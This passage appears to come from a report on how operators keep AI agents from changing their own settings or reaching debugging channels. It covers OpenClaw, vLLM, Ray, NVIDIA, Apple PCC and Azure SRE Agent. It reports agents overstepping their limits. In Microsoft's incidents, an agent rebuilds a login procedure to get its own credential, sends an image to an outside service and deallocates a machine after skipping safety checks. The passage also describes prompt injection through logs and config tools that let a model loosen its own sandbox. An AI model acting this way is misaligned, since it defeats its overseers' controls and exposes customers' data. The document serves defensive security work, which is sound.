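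Restarting the gateway can put earlier changes into effect. OpenClaw tells owners to restart it after changing a plugin's code, so a restart may be what makes the edited code run. OpenClaw's *Slash commands* for version 2026.2.5 lists /restart as off by default, while the current documentation lists it as on. An owner who relied on the old default would now need to turn the command off explicitly.

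Some debugging commands show information without changing settings. Only the owner can use /diagnostics, which packages a support report and asks for approval every time. If the command is used in a group chat, the gateway sends the report to the owner privately. Other commands display the agent's reasoning, its tools' output or messages from plugins. OpenClaw warns against using them in groups, where everyone would see the result.

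### The model's own route to the settings

Switching off /config does not stop the model from changing settings, because the model calls tools rather than typing commands. OpenClaw has had a tool for changing settings, under various names, for most of its history.

The older tool, called gateway, could write settings directly. Its designers knew that a model might misuse it, so they added a list of settings that the model could not change. According to OSV's *GHSA-7jm2-g593-4qrc*, an entry in a public database of faults in open-source software, the list in versions before 2026.4.20 omitted the sandbox policy, the switch that enables plugins and the gateway's own login settings, among others. A model under prompt injection could therefore loosen its own sandbox if it had access to the tool. OSV gives the fault a medium severity score of 6.0 and notes that it did not let a stranger take over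 the gateway remotely.

After the repair, unsafe changes still got past the list in versions before 2026.4.23, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-45006* (2026), which scores the flaw 7.7 (high). Vulners' *OpenClaw's gateway config mutation guard allowed unsafe model-driven config writes* explains that people maintained the list by hand, and it did not keep up as settings were added. Protected paths in coding assistants have the same weakness.

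OpenClaw's developers have since removed the write function from the gateway tool. The tool can still read settings, which may reveal secrets, and it can update or restart the installation when the owner asks. An earlier edition of OpenClaw's *Tool and agent permissions* listed no restart function for the tool, so its powers have grown slightly again.

To change a setting, a model now has to use another tool, also called openclaw. The tool passes the request to a second agent that can only propose operations from a fixed set, such as changing a setting, installing a plugin or creating a new agent. The gateway checks the proposed operation against the permissions of the session that requested it. It then either applies the change or asks a person, and it checks the permissions again immediately before writing.

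The human approval step is well designed. According to OpenClaw's documentation, a person must press a button or send a command that names the request, and a plain "yes" in the chat does not count. An approval covers only the exact change shown, and a request expires after ten minutes. If somebody stops the agent's run, a later approval cannot restart the run.

However, in a session with full access, the gateway applies permitted changes without anyone's approval. The owner doesn't have to choose full access explicitly, because the gateway can infer it when the agent already has unrestricted shell access on the machine. This inference is reasonable up to a point, since such an agent could probably edit the settings file anyway, but it means the most common personal setup has the fewest approvals.

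An owner can require a person's approval even in full access by setting `tools.openclaw.autoApproveChanges` to false. Setting it to true gives the agent standing authority to administer OpenClaw, including making changes that let code run on the machine even when the agent's own shell tool is denied. Only the owner can grant this authority, either by changing the setting directly or by approving that exact change.

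According to OpenClaw's documentation, an agent can install a plugin at a user's request from Telegram even if no one has enabled the typed /plugins command. The user may still have to accept an unfamiliar source or approve what the plugin can do.

### Denying the tools

An owner can remove a tool from the model by adding the tool's name to `tools.deny`, which overrides any list that allows it. For an agent that handles untrusted content, OpenClaw recommends denying the gateway tool, the scheduling tool and two tools that start or message other sessions. The recommended list omits the openclaw tool, through which the model now requests changes to settings. An owner who wants to block these requests too can add `"openclaw"` to the four recommended entries.

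She can instead deny a whole group. OpenClaw's *Configuration — tool policy* lists both tools in `group:automation`, along with scheduling and plugin management. The three restricted tool profiles leave out the openclaw tool unless somebody adds it, but an installation with no profile does not filter the built-in tools.

A stricter setting, `tools.gatewayPolicy`, lists the only tools a model may use and, for tools with several functions, the only functions it may use. The setting rejects wildcards and groups, so a tool added by an update stays unavailable until the owner names it. Changing the policy requires a restart, and people keep their own administrative access. This setting would be the better choice for an agent that answers the public for the retailer in the first section, because the agent's designers know which few tools it needs. It would be tiresome for a personal agent, because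 the owner would have to change the list whenever she thought of a new use for the agent.

These measures are not enough if the agent keeps an unrestricted shell, because a shell under the owner's account can edit openclaw.json without calling either administrative tool. OpenClaw's *Sandbox vs tool policy vs elevated* advises owners who want a read-only agent to deny the shell tools as well as the file-writing ones, unless a sandbox or other boundary already makes the files read-only. The same advice applies to protecting openclaw.json.

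### A repair channel with no model in it

An owner who denies her agent every administrative tool still needs a way to fix it if it breaks while she is away. OpenClaw has an emergency mode for this. The owner sends a command from a private chat, the gateway matches it against a fixed grammar, and she confirms the plan it returns. In this mode, the gateway never uses a model and rejects natural language. OpenClaw's stated reason is that a broken or compromised agent should not be able to edit the settings.

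This is close to what a developer would want from an administrative interface that excludes the model. Approvals work once and expire after 15 minutes, and the gateway does not install plugins this way because installing them would download code. But the emergency mode works only when the agent already has unsandboxed control of the machine. OpenClaw directs owners of sandboxed agents to the computer itself, so the people who have restricted their agents most carefully cannot repair them by chat.

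### Testing agents that can rewrite their own configuration

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave six agents the ability to rewrite their own configuration files, and twenty researchers tested the agents for two weeks. The study was exploratory and had no control group.

One well-documented case in a study like this is enough to establish that a failure is possible. The study can also uncover failures that nobody would have thought to include in a benchmark, because twenty inventive people given two weeks will try unusual things. But it cannot give a failure rate for ordinary use, since most owners do not have a team of researchers trying to break their agents. It also cannot show that the ability to rewrite configuration caused a failure. That would require testing similar agents with read-only configuration against the same people and requests.

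Self-modification also makes the results harder to interpret. If an agent changes its instructions on the third day, the researchers who talk to it on the tenth are testing a different agent, and their results depend on what happened earlier. The sample was already small, with only six agents.

*AutoRedClaw* includes a benchmark that is less realistic but gives repeatable results. It has 30 attack cases for each type of instruction, memory or skill file. On OpenClaw the average success rate was above 60 per cent on both of its measures, and on Claude Code it was above 20 per cent. The cases came from attacks that the project's automated search had already collected, so these figures do not estimate how often an ordinary user will encounter a successful attack. They do suggest that protecting openclaw.json still leaves an agent considerably exposed, because altered instructions can make it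 behave badly without changing its formal permissions.

### Outsiders' text in the logs

OpenClaw's agent can read the gateway's logs, as a developer would, when its owner asks for help with a fault. Servers log failed connections and malformed requests, including some of what the sender wrote, so an outsider can use the log for prompt injection by sending a request that contains instructions for the agent.

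OpenClaw fixed a fault of this type in early 2026. GitLab's *OpenClaw log poisoning (indirect prompt injection) via WebSocket headers* (2026) reports that versions before 2026.2.13 copied certain text from connecting programs into the log without cleaning it or limiting its length. This happened even when the connection closed before it was complete, so an outsider who could reach the gateway did not need a login to leave text where the agent might read it later.

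Eye Security, a security company that published an account of the fault, classifies it as a risk of indirect prompt injection, not as a way to run commands directly. In the company's own test, OpenClaw noticed the planted text, raised an alert and refused to act on it. This result is reassuring only for that attempt, because the refusal came from the agent's judgement and not from a technical barrier.

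The danger depends on what else the agent can do while it reads. An agent that cannot change its own settings might give the owner a wrong diagnosis. With full access and automatic approval, the same agent might follow the planted text and change its own configuration, perhaps treating this as the repair she asked for. Debugging sessions are especially vulnerable because the owner expects the agent to propose changes and tends to accept them.

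Cleaning and shortening the text helps but cannot remove the problem, because a useful log has to record some of what outsiders sent. It is safer to let the agent read logs only in a session without a shell or administrative tools. The agent can then explain what it thinks went wrong, and a person can make the change.

### A policy outside the sandbox

OpenClaw uses a value in a settings file to keep a command off by default. An agent with full access can change that file, so the setting cannot reliably restrict it. NVIDIA's OpenShell avoids this weakness by keeping the agent's policy, the rules about what it may do, outside the sandbox in which the agent runs. Even if the agent convinces itself that it needs more access and edits every file in the sandbox, it cannot change those rules.

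The switch for /config controls only one way of changing settings, so the owner has to find and close the others separately. An external policy adds protection because it applies to everything that runs inside the boundary, including the shell, plugins and newly added tools.

How much a sandbox contains depends on which parts of OpenClaw run inside it. OpenClaw's own sandboxing can cover the whole gateway or only the tools. If it covers only the tools, the gateway and its plugins stay on the host. Sandboxing the whole gateway also contains a faulty plugin. But some OpenClaw features are designed to act outside the sandbox. For instance, if the owner has paired a Mac, the gateway can run commands on it, so a policy that permits that connection in effect extends the agent's reach to a second computer.

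The person who writes the policy still has to decide what the agent needs. If she lets it write to openclaw.json, it can keep changing OpenClaw's settings inside the sandbox. If she lets it read her files and send email, it can send her files to a stranger without breaking any rule. A narrow policy avoids this, but she will be tempted to widen it each time something fails. She also has to ensure that no tool acting outside the sandbox can change the policy, which means tracing indirect write access, as with a coding assistant.

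## vLLM, NVIDIA and Apple: debugging switched off or removed on model servers

A model server holds a language model's weights, the numbers that training produced and that determine how the model behaves. An agent that can edit its own settings file can widen its permissions. Control of the model server is more serious, because anyone who has it may be able to replace the weights and so swap the retailer's assistant for a different model.

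The retailer's harness only needs to send text requests to its model server, so its developers can restrict the server's other channels much more tightly than an OpenClaw owner can restrict an agent she wants to repair from her phone. How tightly depends on what they run. vLLM, an open-source program for running language models, includes debugging functions but keeps them off until an operator enables them. NVIDIA's data-centre processors have a mode that disables debugging hardware and lets a customer check remotely that the mode is on. Apple left the debugging tools out of its production servers altogether. Each design is stronger than the one before it, because turning on a disabled tool is easier than installing a missing one.

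### vLLM's development endpoints

Programs use vLLM by sending web requests to addresses on the server, called endpoints. For example, the endpoint `/v1/chat/completions` returns the model's next reply in a conversation. Other endpoints are for the server's developers. The *Security* page of vLLM's documentation lists eight of these that are available only when the operator has set `VLLM_SERVER_DEV_MODE` to 1.

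One of the eight returns the server's detailed configuration. Three clear caches, where the server keeps earlier work for reuse, and three put the engine to sleep, wake it up or check whether it is asleep. These could interrupt the service but would not otherwise do much harm. The last, `/collective_rpc`, runs whichever of the engine's internal functions the caller names. Developers can use it for things no other endpoint offers, but nobody can predict what a caller might do with it. vLLM's developers call it "extremely dangerous" and tell operators never to enable development mode in production.

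As with OpenClaw's chat commands, debugging is off by default, but the switch is in a better place. It is an environment variable of the model server, which a customer-service assistant's tools normally cannot change. They would need indirect write access, such as the ability to edit the script that starts the server.

Several other functions have their own switches. The profiler measures where the program spends its time, and its endpoints appear only after an operator configures it. Two settings control whether anyone can load LoRA adapters while the server is running. These adapters are small sets of extra weights that alter the model's behaviour.

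vLLM also accepts plugins that add endpoints. It loads them only if the operator has listed them by name, whereas most other kinds of vLLM plugin load automatically. The stricter rule makes sense, because an endpoint plugin can reach the same internal functions as `/collective_rpc`. It can also take over an existing address, since vLLM does not yet check for conflicts. An operator who copies a list of plugins from another deployment without reading it could therefore reopen what she closed by leaving development mode off.

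### Control endpoints that the API key does not cover

An operator can require an API key, a secret that a program must include in its requests. According to vLLM's current documentation, the key protects only addresses that begin with `/v1`, `/v2`, `/inference` or `/cohere`.

| Endpoints | When available | API key checked | What a caller can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addresses under the four protected prefixes | Many without a special setting | Yes, if the operator has set one | Request text and other model output |
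| `/invocations`, `/score`, `/classify` and similar | Without a special setting | No | Request model output |
| `/pause`, `/abort_requests`, `/update_weights` and similar | On servers that generate text | No | Stop the service, discard work in progress or change the weights |
| Development endpoints | Only in development mode | No | Read the configuration, clear caches, put the engine to sleep or run its internal functions |
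| Profiler endpoints | Only when the operator configures profiling | No | Start and stop the profiler |
| gRPC, a separate interface for calls between programs | Only when the operator gives it a port | No | Request output, pause the engine, start configured weight updates or shut down a managed engine |

The third row is surprising because `/update_weights` can change the model's behaviour, yet the key does not cover it. vLLM's developers classify it as an operational control, so it is available even when development mode is off. In some kinds of reinforcement learning, a training program uses it to repeatedly send new weights to the server that generates the model's practice answers. A retailer's server never receives weights this way, so the endpoint would be off there under the principle of fail-safe defaults.

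The documentation has been unreliable about which endpoints the key protects. An edition from September 2026 listed one generation endpoint as both protected by the key and accessible without it. The current edition no longer lists that endpoint as accessible without the key. An operator would do better to test each endpoint by sending a request without the key, much as Joshi suggests testing settings channels with the agent's credential.

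vLLM's developers recommend putting a reverse proxy in front of the server. This is a program that receives all outside requests and passes on only those for addresses the operator has listed. A firewall that filters by port can't do the same job, because text requests and control requests arrive at the same port.

But the proxy checks only the traffic that goes through it. vLLM can connect a model to tools, including a demonstration tool that runs the model's code in a container, a packaged environment with its own files. By default, the container has no network isolation and may be able to reach the host's internal services. The developers are especially worried about this because prompt injection can influence the code. If the retailer added such a tool on the same machine, the assistant's code might reach the control endpoints without going through the proxy. So the firewall should let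 only the proxy connect to the model server, and the tool's container should have no route to that server.

A tool that can write to vLLM's cache folders may be able to run code in the model server without calling any endpoint, because vLLM loads the folders' contents without checking their integrity and some of the file formats can run code. This is indirect write access, and leaving development mode off does not prevent it. The operator has to make sure that only the server's own account can write to those folders.

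### Ray's change from a trusted network to a token

Ray is open-source software that spreads computing work over a cluster of machines. It has a web dashboard for inspecting the cluster and an interface for submitting jobs. A job is a program, so the job interface runs code by design, and operators can't switch off code execution without making the cluster useless.

For years, Ray's developers left operators to restrict access to its dashboard. In *Need of ray dashboard authentication*, a thread on the project's forum, a user asked whether the dashboard could require a login. The reply was that Ray had no built-in authentication but a reverse proxy could provide it. Ray's 2024 documentation warned operators not to expose the dashboard publicly without authentication. Following this advice could keep out people on the internet, but not an agent already inside the trusted network.

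Ray 2.52.0 introduced token authentication. Anyscale, the company behind Ray, described it as the first built-in protection for the dashboard and internal interfaces, and said it made secure defaults the new norm. But Ray's *Token Authentication*, which explains the design, listed "disabled" as the default mode, so authentication would have stayed off for an operator who upgraded without changing her settings.

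The default has since changed. According to Ray's current documentation, version 2.59 turns on authentication for local clusters, and version 2.61 extends this to all clusters, including those spread over several machines. In 2.59, however, if someone starts a local cluster from the command line and no token exists, Ray starts it without authentication and logs a warning. Operators can also turn authentication off. When it is on, Ray rejects jobs submitted without the token.

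The whole cluster shares a single secret token, which never expires. By default, Ray stores it unencrypted in the user's home folder and uses it automatically when a script finds a running local cluster. A coding assistant's script running under a developer's account can therefore connect to her cluster as she would, and Ray cannot distinguish its connection from hers.

An operator who wants to distinguish them can use Kubernetes, a system for managing programs across many machines. Ray can check permissions through Kubernetes, so each person or program has an account with its own rights to a particular cluster, and the agent's account can lack permission to submit jobs. A shared token is easier to set up and much better than no authentication, but only separate accounts let the operator withhold permissions from the agent that other users have.

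### NVIDIA's confidential-computing modes

Whoever runs the machine can change a setting in vLLM or Ray without telling anyone, so if the retailer rents its model server, it has to trust the provider's claim that development mode is off. NVIDIA's confidential-computing modes give a customer better evidence about the graphics processing unit (GPU), the chip that does most of a model's arithmetic.

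Confidential computing protects code and data while a computer is working on them, including from the computer's owner. The customer's software runs in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that runs on a physical one, called the host. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) lists NVIDIA's main goals as preventing the host from reading or altering anything in the virtual machine and resisting basic physical attacks. The host's main processor needs a matching feature from Intel or AMD.

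Debugging hardware conflicts with these goals because its purpose is to show what a chip is doing. Performance counters, for example, record events on the chip so that developers can see why a program is slow, but an observer could also use them to infer what the program is working on. JTAG, a standard connection for testing electronic components, also gives engineers access to the chip. Servers also have a management controller, a small separate computer that lets technicians work remotely as if they had plugged in a keyboard and monitor.

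NVIDIA offers three modes on its H100 processor:

| Mode | Performance counters | Confidential-computing protections | Suitable use |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC-Off | Available | Inactive | Ordinary work |
| CC-On | Disabled | Active | Confidential work in production |
| CC-DevTools | Available | Incomplete | Measuring performance with test data |

In confidential mode, NVIDIA also disables JTAG and limits what the management controller can read from the GPU to the card's general health. The developer-tools mode turns the performance counters back on so that developers can measure how their software performs when it has to encrypt its transfers.

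NVIDIA's materials are inconsistent about how much protection remains in developer-tools mode. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe all the encryption paths as enabled. *Hopper Confidential Computing How it Works under the Hood*, a set of NVIDIA slides, lists the protections as off, although the driver uses the same paths. Both descriptions could be true if the software goes through the same steps but the GPU doesn't enforce secrecy. Either way, customers' conversations should not go on a GPU in this mode.

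According to the slides, the mode cannot change while the GPU is running. An engineer who wants the counters therefore has to stop the work first. Neither she nor a program that has taken over the customer's virtual machine can turn them on during a live conversation.

Large models often need several GPUs working together. NVIDIA's newer Blackwell GPUs encrypt the data passing between them, whereas the eight-GPU arrangement on the Hopper generation leaves it unencrypted. NVIDIA added Blackwell to its white paper in August 2025. In NVIDIA's benchmarks, Blackwell GPUs in confidential mode ran at up to 98 per cent of normal speed. That is the vendor's best case, but it suggests that speed alone is a weak reason to leave the protections off.

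### How a customer checks the mode

Attestation is signed evidence of a machine's state that someone can check remotely. On Blackwell, it depends on a private key that NVIDIA builds into each GPU during manufacture and never exposes to the host, software or firmware (the low-level software that runs on the chip itself).

Suppose the retailer rents a GPU and wants to check that its provider has not left debugging on. When the GPU starts, it loads only firmware that NVIDIA has signed and records hashes of security-relevant parts of its state, called measurements. The retailer's virtual machine then establishes a shared encryption key with the GPU and requests a report of these measurements, signed with a key that traces back to NVIDIA. The retailer, or a verification service it trusts, checks the signature and compares the measurements with the expected values. The retailer sends customers'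 conversations to the GPU only if the signature is valid and the measurements match.

If the provider had started the GPU in developer-tools mode, the check would fail. According to NVIDIA's release notes for Hopper, GPUs in this mode are clearly identified. The provider can't alter the report to hide the mode because it doesn't have the signing key.

Attestation protects only customers who use it. In confidential mode, the driver blocks all work until the attestation software marks the GPU as ready or the customer does so manually. In developer-tools mode, the GPU is marked as ready automatically, so a GPU in the wrong mode will still work for a customer who forgets the check.

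The customer must also trust NVIDIA even after a successful check, which shows that the GPU runs firmware NVIDIA approved but not that the firmware is free of faults. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025), an independent study of Hopper, cites a lack of public specifications and pieces together how the system works from scattered sources. NVIDIA says the design is not meant to stop sophisticated physical attacks.

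The GPU's report also doesn't cover ordinary software, so the retailer needs evidence about the software as well as the chip. If an engineer starts vLLM in development mode inside the protected virtual machine, the GPU still passes attestation, and any program inside that machine may be able to call the development endpoints.

### Private Cloud Compute: no shell and no debugger

In 2024 Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute (PCC), a set of servers that handle AI requests too demanding for an iPhone, iPad or Mac. Apple built its own hardware for PCC, along with a reduced operating system based on iOS and macOS.

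Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* has five requirements, one of which rules out privileged access at run time. Apple's staff must have no interface that lets them bypass the privacy guarantees, even while fixing an outage. This is stricter than normal practice, because cloud companies usually keep a remote shell (a command line that an administrator can use over the network) for emergencies.

Apple argues against the shell because a company can carefully control who may open one, but it is very hard to limit what an administrator does once she is connected. Somebody backing up a failing server in a hurry might copy users' data by accident. Criminals also look for administrators' credentials because they give access to the shell. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege supports Apple's argument, since a shell gives its user far more power than any single repair needs.

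Apple therefore left out the remote shell, interactive debugging and the tools that debugging depends on. No one can put a PCC server into Developer Mode, which enables functions for programmers on other Apple devices.

Apple uses code signing to stop an intruder from installing the missing tools. A PCC server runs only programs on a list that Apple has signed and approved for that server. The Secure Enclave, a separate security processor, loads the list, and nothing can add to it while the server is running. The same mechanism stops programs from generating new machine code as they run, which is another common way to get unapproved code onto a machine.

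PCC also restricts logging. Most server software lets programmers write any text to the log, so a line added to trace a fault may record a user's whole request. PCC has no general-purpose logging, and only log entries and measurements that Apple has defined in advance and audited may leave the server. If the retailer adopted this rule, its log entry for a failed reply might contain an error code, the model's version and the length of the request, with no field that could hold the customer's words. Restricting what goes into the log does not by itself prevent someone from altering it afterwards.

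Apple has removed open-ended access but kept some limited administrative functions. ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026) reproduces the contents list of Apple's PCC Security Guide from a capture it dates to 7 July 2026. The list includes a section on "privacy-aware management, observation, and debug capabilities" and others on settings that can change at run time. A company copying the design would need to examine what each of the remaining functions can change.

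### Published software images

Because users can't inspect Apple's servers in person for a hidden shell, Apple publishes the software of every production release for outsiders to inspect. It also records each release's measurements in a public log that it cannot change without detection. Before a phone sends a request, it checks the server's attestation against this log and encrypts the request so that only servers running a listed release can read it.

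If an Apple engineer secretly built a version of the server software with a debugger in it, phones would not send it any data unless that version was in the log. Apple has to publish any software it puts in the log, so a researcher might then find the debugger. NVIDIA's attestation has no equivalent check, because outsiders mostly can't examine the firmware it identifies.

However, Apple promises only to publish the software within 90 days of adding a release to the log, or sooner if the relevant software updates come out, so a phone may trust a release that no outsider has read yet. A hidden debugger is likely to be discovered eventually, which should deter Apple from adding one, but it could be used before anyone finds it.

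Reading compiled software is also slow. Apple has made it easier by publishing the source code of some components, including the program that filters the logs, according to its *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*. Apple offers rewards, such as $100,000 for a way to run code that the attestation doesn't cover and up to $1 million for the most serious attacks on users' requests. It also commissioned an independent examination of its controls over how it sets up PCC servers.

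In June 2026, Apple extended PCC to Google's data centres. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* keeps the same five requirements but applies them to different hardware, including NVIDIA GPUs in confidential mode, Intel processors and Google's Titan security chip. NVIDIA says the GPUs are from its Blackwell generation. As well as using confidential computing, Apple applies the rule against privileged access to everything from the firmware and the host's operating system to the application, and it requires evidence from at least two independent vendors for components that could leak users' data if compromised.

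Google Cloud (2026) describes the platform as meeting Apple's goals for security and transparency. Apple was more cautious, writing that the system would move gradually towards full protections during a summer preview. InfoQ (2026) reports that Apple's own servers still run alongside Google's and that an updated security guide is due later in the year. Until outsiders can check the details, the older Apple servers are the better-documented example.

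### Whether the measures keep a model out

NVIDIA and Apple designed these measures mainly to protect data from operators and intruders. Restricting what a model can do was not their stated purpose. A simple inference is that the measures also deny a model the debugging channel, because software cannot call an interface that is absent.

A model that only produces text can't call a debugging interface, so removing the interface starts to matter when tools run on or near the model server, as they now do in PCC. The Security Guide's contents list includes PCC Agent, a component that carries out tasks by coordinating tools across several servers. If an injected instruction told such an agent to open a shell on its server, the attempt would fail because the server has no shell. The same instruction might succeed on an ordinary cloud server that keeps a shell for emergencies.

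The inference holds only while the interface cannot be restored. Restoring it on a PCC server would require a new release that goes through Apple's signing process and the public log. An NVIDIA GPU would need a restart in another mode, which a customer who checked would notice. With vLLM, changing the startup settings is enough, and the harness would not detect the change.

It also doesn't cover the interfaces that remain. Apple's evidence is about privacy, and checking whether PCC's remaining management functions leak users' data doesn't test whether an agent could reach them.

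### Finding faults without a debugger

Debuggers and shells exist because production systems fail in ways that nobody predicted, and PCC's engineers have to manage without them.

Suppose the retailer adopts Apple's rules, and one reply in 50,000 is then cut off in the middle. An engineer with a shell could log in to an affected server, read the failed requests and perhaps notice that they all contain a particular kind of postcode. Without a shell, she has only the error code, the model's version and the length of each request. If none of these explains the fault, she has to think of a new field to log, get it through review, release new software and wait for the fault to happen again.

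She could try to reproduce the fault on a test server instead. If each test request has a probability *p* of triggering it, the chance of missing it in *n* independent requests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To bring this below 5 per cent, she needs about 3/*p* requests, which here is 150,000. A computer can send that many, but the estimate assumes her test requests resemble real ones, which she isn't allowed to see. If her invented customers all have tidy postcodes, she could send ten million requests without triggering the fault.

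A PCC server changes the encryption keys of its data storage at every restart and doesn't keep the old ones, so anything it wrote there before the restart is unreadable afterwards. This protects users, but engineers lose the files they would normally examine after a crash.

Vendors mainly respond by moving debugging elsewhere. vLLM's developers intend development mode for development machines, and NVIDIA's developer-tools mode lets engineers measure performance on a GPU that holds no real data. Apple's Virtual Research Environment runs PCC's software in a virtual machine on a Mac, where researchers can modify the software and attach a debugger. Apple says the application software is identical to that on a real server, while the startup process and the core of the operating system have small changes.

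This should work well for faults in the application software, which an engineer can repeat once she knows what causes them. It helps less with faults that depend on the physical hardware, or on thousands of servers exchanging requests at a busy time. Apple has promised researchers access to live Apple servers in Google's data centres, running in a special research mode. That would cover some hardware faults, though probably not those that appear only under heavy use.

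The other reply is that engineers can use structured logs, which work for the failures they expected. Unlike free text, structured logs have fields that a program can easily count and compare. Engineers also learn from each unexpected failure what to record next time, so the logs should improve. But every extra field may reveal something about users, so Apple has several layers of review, and these take time that an engineer doesn't have during an outage.

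Some companies let a little more diagnostic data leave the server. A crash dump, which is a copy of a program's memory at the moment it failed, is often the most useful evidence of a fault, but it may contain a user's request. NCC Group (2025), a security consultancy, reviewed Google's comparable service, Private AI Compute, including administrators' access and the export of crash dumps. It assessed whether the system's configuration would keep private data from leaking when an application crashed. A company that exports filtered dumps can diagnose more faults, but it depends on the filter to remove private data.

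Removing the debugging interface is harder for a small company than for Apple. Apple can maintain a research version of its servers, pay outsiders to examine them and wait for a reviewed release to fix a fault. A retailer with two engineers and a broken checkout probably can't. It can easily leave vLLM's development mode off and test on a separate machine, but it will want some way to get into the production server when nothing else works.

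## Azure SRE Agent: temporary privileges for an agent that runs production systems

When an engineer or an agent needs access to production servers for a repair, a company can grant a temporary privilege, which covers only that repair and expires automatically. A standing privilege stays valid whether or not anyone is using it.

Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent is a difficult case for restricting access because it needs diagnostic and administrative channels to do its job. Azure is Microsoft's cloud, where customers rent servers, databases and other resources, and SRE stands for site reliability engineering, the work of keeping online services running. The agent reads logs and performance measurements, works out why a service is failing, and then restarts it, gives it more capacity or changes its configuration. Apple could leave the shell out of its PCC servers because they can answer requests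 without one. Microsoft and its customers instead have to decide how much access the agent gets, for how long and on whose authority.

### Mistakes without an attacker

After running the agent in production for a year, Microsoft published an account of four incidents, none involving an attacker, that led its engineers to redesign the system.

In an early test, the agent's short-lived GitHub credential expired while it was preparing a code change. The harness was supposed to fetch a new one, but the agent read the harness's source code, used it to rebuild the login procedure, asked a researcher to complete the login, and saved the new credentials for later use. In another incident, the agent had no tool for reading a screenshot, so it sent the image to a free text-recognition service on the public internet. This was a test image, but it could have been a customer's data.

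The agent also found a credential that a customer had left in a code repository. It repeated the credential in its report and stored a copy in its memory with a reminder not to use it. The reminder did not help much, because the secret was now in two more places where nobody would think to replace it.

In the last incident, the agent was supposed to deallocate a virtual machine (shut it down and release it) only after five safety checks. The logging service failed after the third check. The agent remembered a similar case in which deallocation had been safe, and went ahead.

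Short-lived credentials would not have prevented all of this. In the GitHub incident, credential expiry prompted the agent to get its own credential. In the virtual machine incident, the agent had the correct permission but used it wrongly.

### The agent's standing permissions

Azure creates an account for each agent, called a managed identity. According to Microsoft's *Agent Permissions*, this account has no permissions until the customer assigns it some resource groups, which are collections of related resources. The customer also chooses between two permission levels. A Reader agent can view resources, logs and measurements, while a Privileged agent can also change the types of resource that those groups contain. If a Reader agent needs to change something, it must borrow an administrator's permissions.

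The Reader level isn't quite read-only. Microsoft also gives every agent a role that lets it close alerts and update monitoring settings across the whole subscription, which can contain many resource groups. An agent that handles alerts needs to close them. But monitoring settings affect what staff find out when something goes wrong, so a cautious customer might want to withhold permission to change them. According to Microsoft's documentation, customers can remove whole resource groups from the agent but not individual permissions.

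The agent's permissions may outlast its short-lived credentials. Microsoft says a managed-identity token lasts about an hour, after which Azure's software renews it automatically. A thief who copies the token can therefore use it for about an hour at most. The agent's role, however, stays in place until an administrator removes it, so a Privileged agent at the retailer has a standing privilege to restart the order service at any time.

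Microsoft also defines three roles for the people who use the agent. Readers can view its work, Standard Users can talk to it and request repairs, and Administrators can approve actions and change its configuration. Azure checks these roles on the server, so a user who is shown a button by mistake gains no extra permissions.

### A sandbox without credentials

In Microsoft's first design, the harness, the tools, the credentials and the code the model writes shared one machine. The engineers had copied this arrangement from coding assistants, where a person is usually watching. They have since moved the tools and the model-written code into a small virtual machine with its own operating-system kernel. The harness stays outside, where the agent's code can no longer read or change it. A boundary outside the virtual machine lets it connect only to permitted destinations, so if the agent tried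 to send a screenshot to an unknown website, the request would fail.

Tools in the sandbox still need to log in to other services. Microsoft's rule is that the sandbox "can use credentials, but it can't possess them". A tool receives a handle, a string that stands for a credential but is useless by itself. When the tool sends a request, a proxy outside the sandbox checks that the handle belongs to the current tool call, that it matches the destination and the operation, and that nobody has used it before. The proxy then replaces the handle with a real credential as the request leaves. Credentials are also renewed outside the sandbox, so the agent has no login procedure to rebuild when one expires.

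Microsoft's documentation describes this less consistently. In one place, a separate identity service issues a short-lived token to the tool's process. In another, the proxy attaches the token and the tool's code never handles it. The documentation also calls credential theft "structurally impossible", which is too strong, because the output of a legitimate command can contain a password. Microsoft acknowledges this problem in its account of the agent's first year. Its engineers are testing a filter that removes secrets from tool output before the model reads it, so far only inside the company.

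### Approval rules and their exceptions

Customers can run the agent in two main modes, Review and Autonomous. In Review mode, the agent proposes a change to Azure resources and waits for an Administrator to approve it. In Autonomous mode, it makes the change and reports afterwards.

In its account of the agent's first year, Microsoft describes a strict rule under which the agent reads freely, waits for approval before every change and cannot delete anything. The documented defaults are looser. The agent generally defaults to Review mode, but incident response plans and scheduled tasks default to Autonomous mode. Microsoft recommends Review mode for production incidents, so a customer following this advice has to change the default for each incident response plan.

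According to Microsoft, an administrator can also set rules that deny a particular tool, allow it without approval or require approval for it. The harness checks denials first, then permissions, then requirements for approval. Any user can add a rule that allows a tool in her own conversation. Her rule cannot override a denial, but it overrides a requirement for approval, so the tool runs immediately even in Review mode.

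This appears to let a Standard User, who cannot approve actions, get the same result by allowing the tool. The retailer could avoid this by keeping the agent at the Reader level. The agent's account would then lack permission to restart anything, even if a rule allowed the restart tool, and only an Administrator could lend it her permissions.

Administrators can also write hooks, which are checks that run before a tool does. A hook that allows an action overrides even a global denial. Azure logs each override, but a careless hook could still undo a prohibition that the administrator's colleagues rely on.

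According to Microsoft's *Execute Mitigations*, in both modes the agent is barred from running Azure commands that delete resources and any command for Key Vault, Azure's store for passwords and keys. Such rules can leave open another way to perform a blocked action, as Cursor's did. Microsoft's engineers recently closed a gap that let the agent perform an action blocked in one tool by using another.

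### One temporary grant, step by step

Suppose the retailer runs its order service on Azure and has a Reader agent in Review mode. At 2:10 a.m., the service is nearly out of memory and customers can't check out. A temporary grant for the repair would work as follows.

1. **Request.** The agent reads the logs and measurements with its own permissions. It proposes restarting the order service and gives its evidence.
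2. **Policy check.** The harness checks the command against the retailer's rules and looks for a lock on the service. No rule forbids the restart, so the harness tries the command under the agent's own account. Azure refuses because the account can only read.
3. **Approval.** The engineer on call, who is an Administrator, sees the command and the reason it failed. The button says "Grant permissions" instead of the usual "Approve action", because she is lending the agent her own permissions. If she isn't allowed to restart the service herself, the command will still fail.
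4. **Issue.** The identity service creates a credential that carries her authority. The sandbox receives only a handle, which works for restarting this one service.
5. **Use.** The harness runs the command again, and the proxy replaces the handle with the credential. The service restarts, and the agent checks that memory use has fallen.
6. **Expiry.** The handle stops working after one request, and the agent goes back to its own account.
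7. **Review.** In the morning, a colleague reads the record of the command, the engineer's decision and the result. Microsoft logs tool calls, Azure commands and approval decisions as separate events in the customer's monitoring service.

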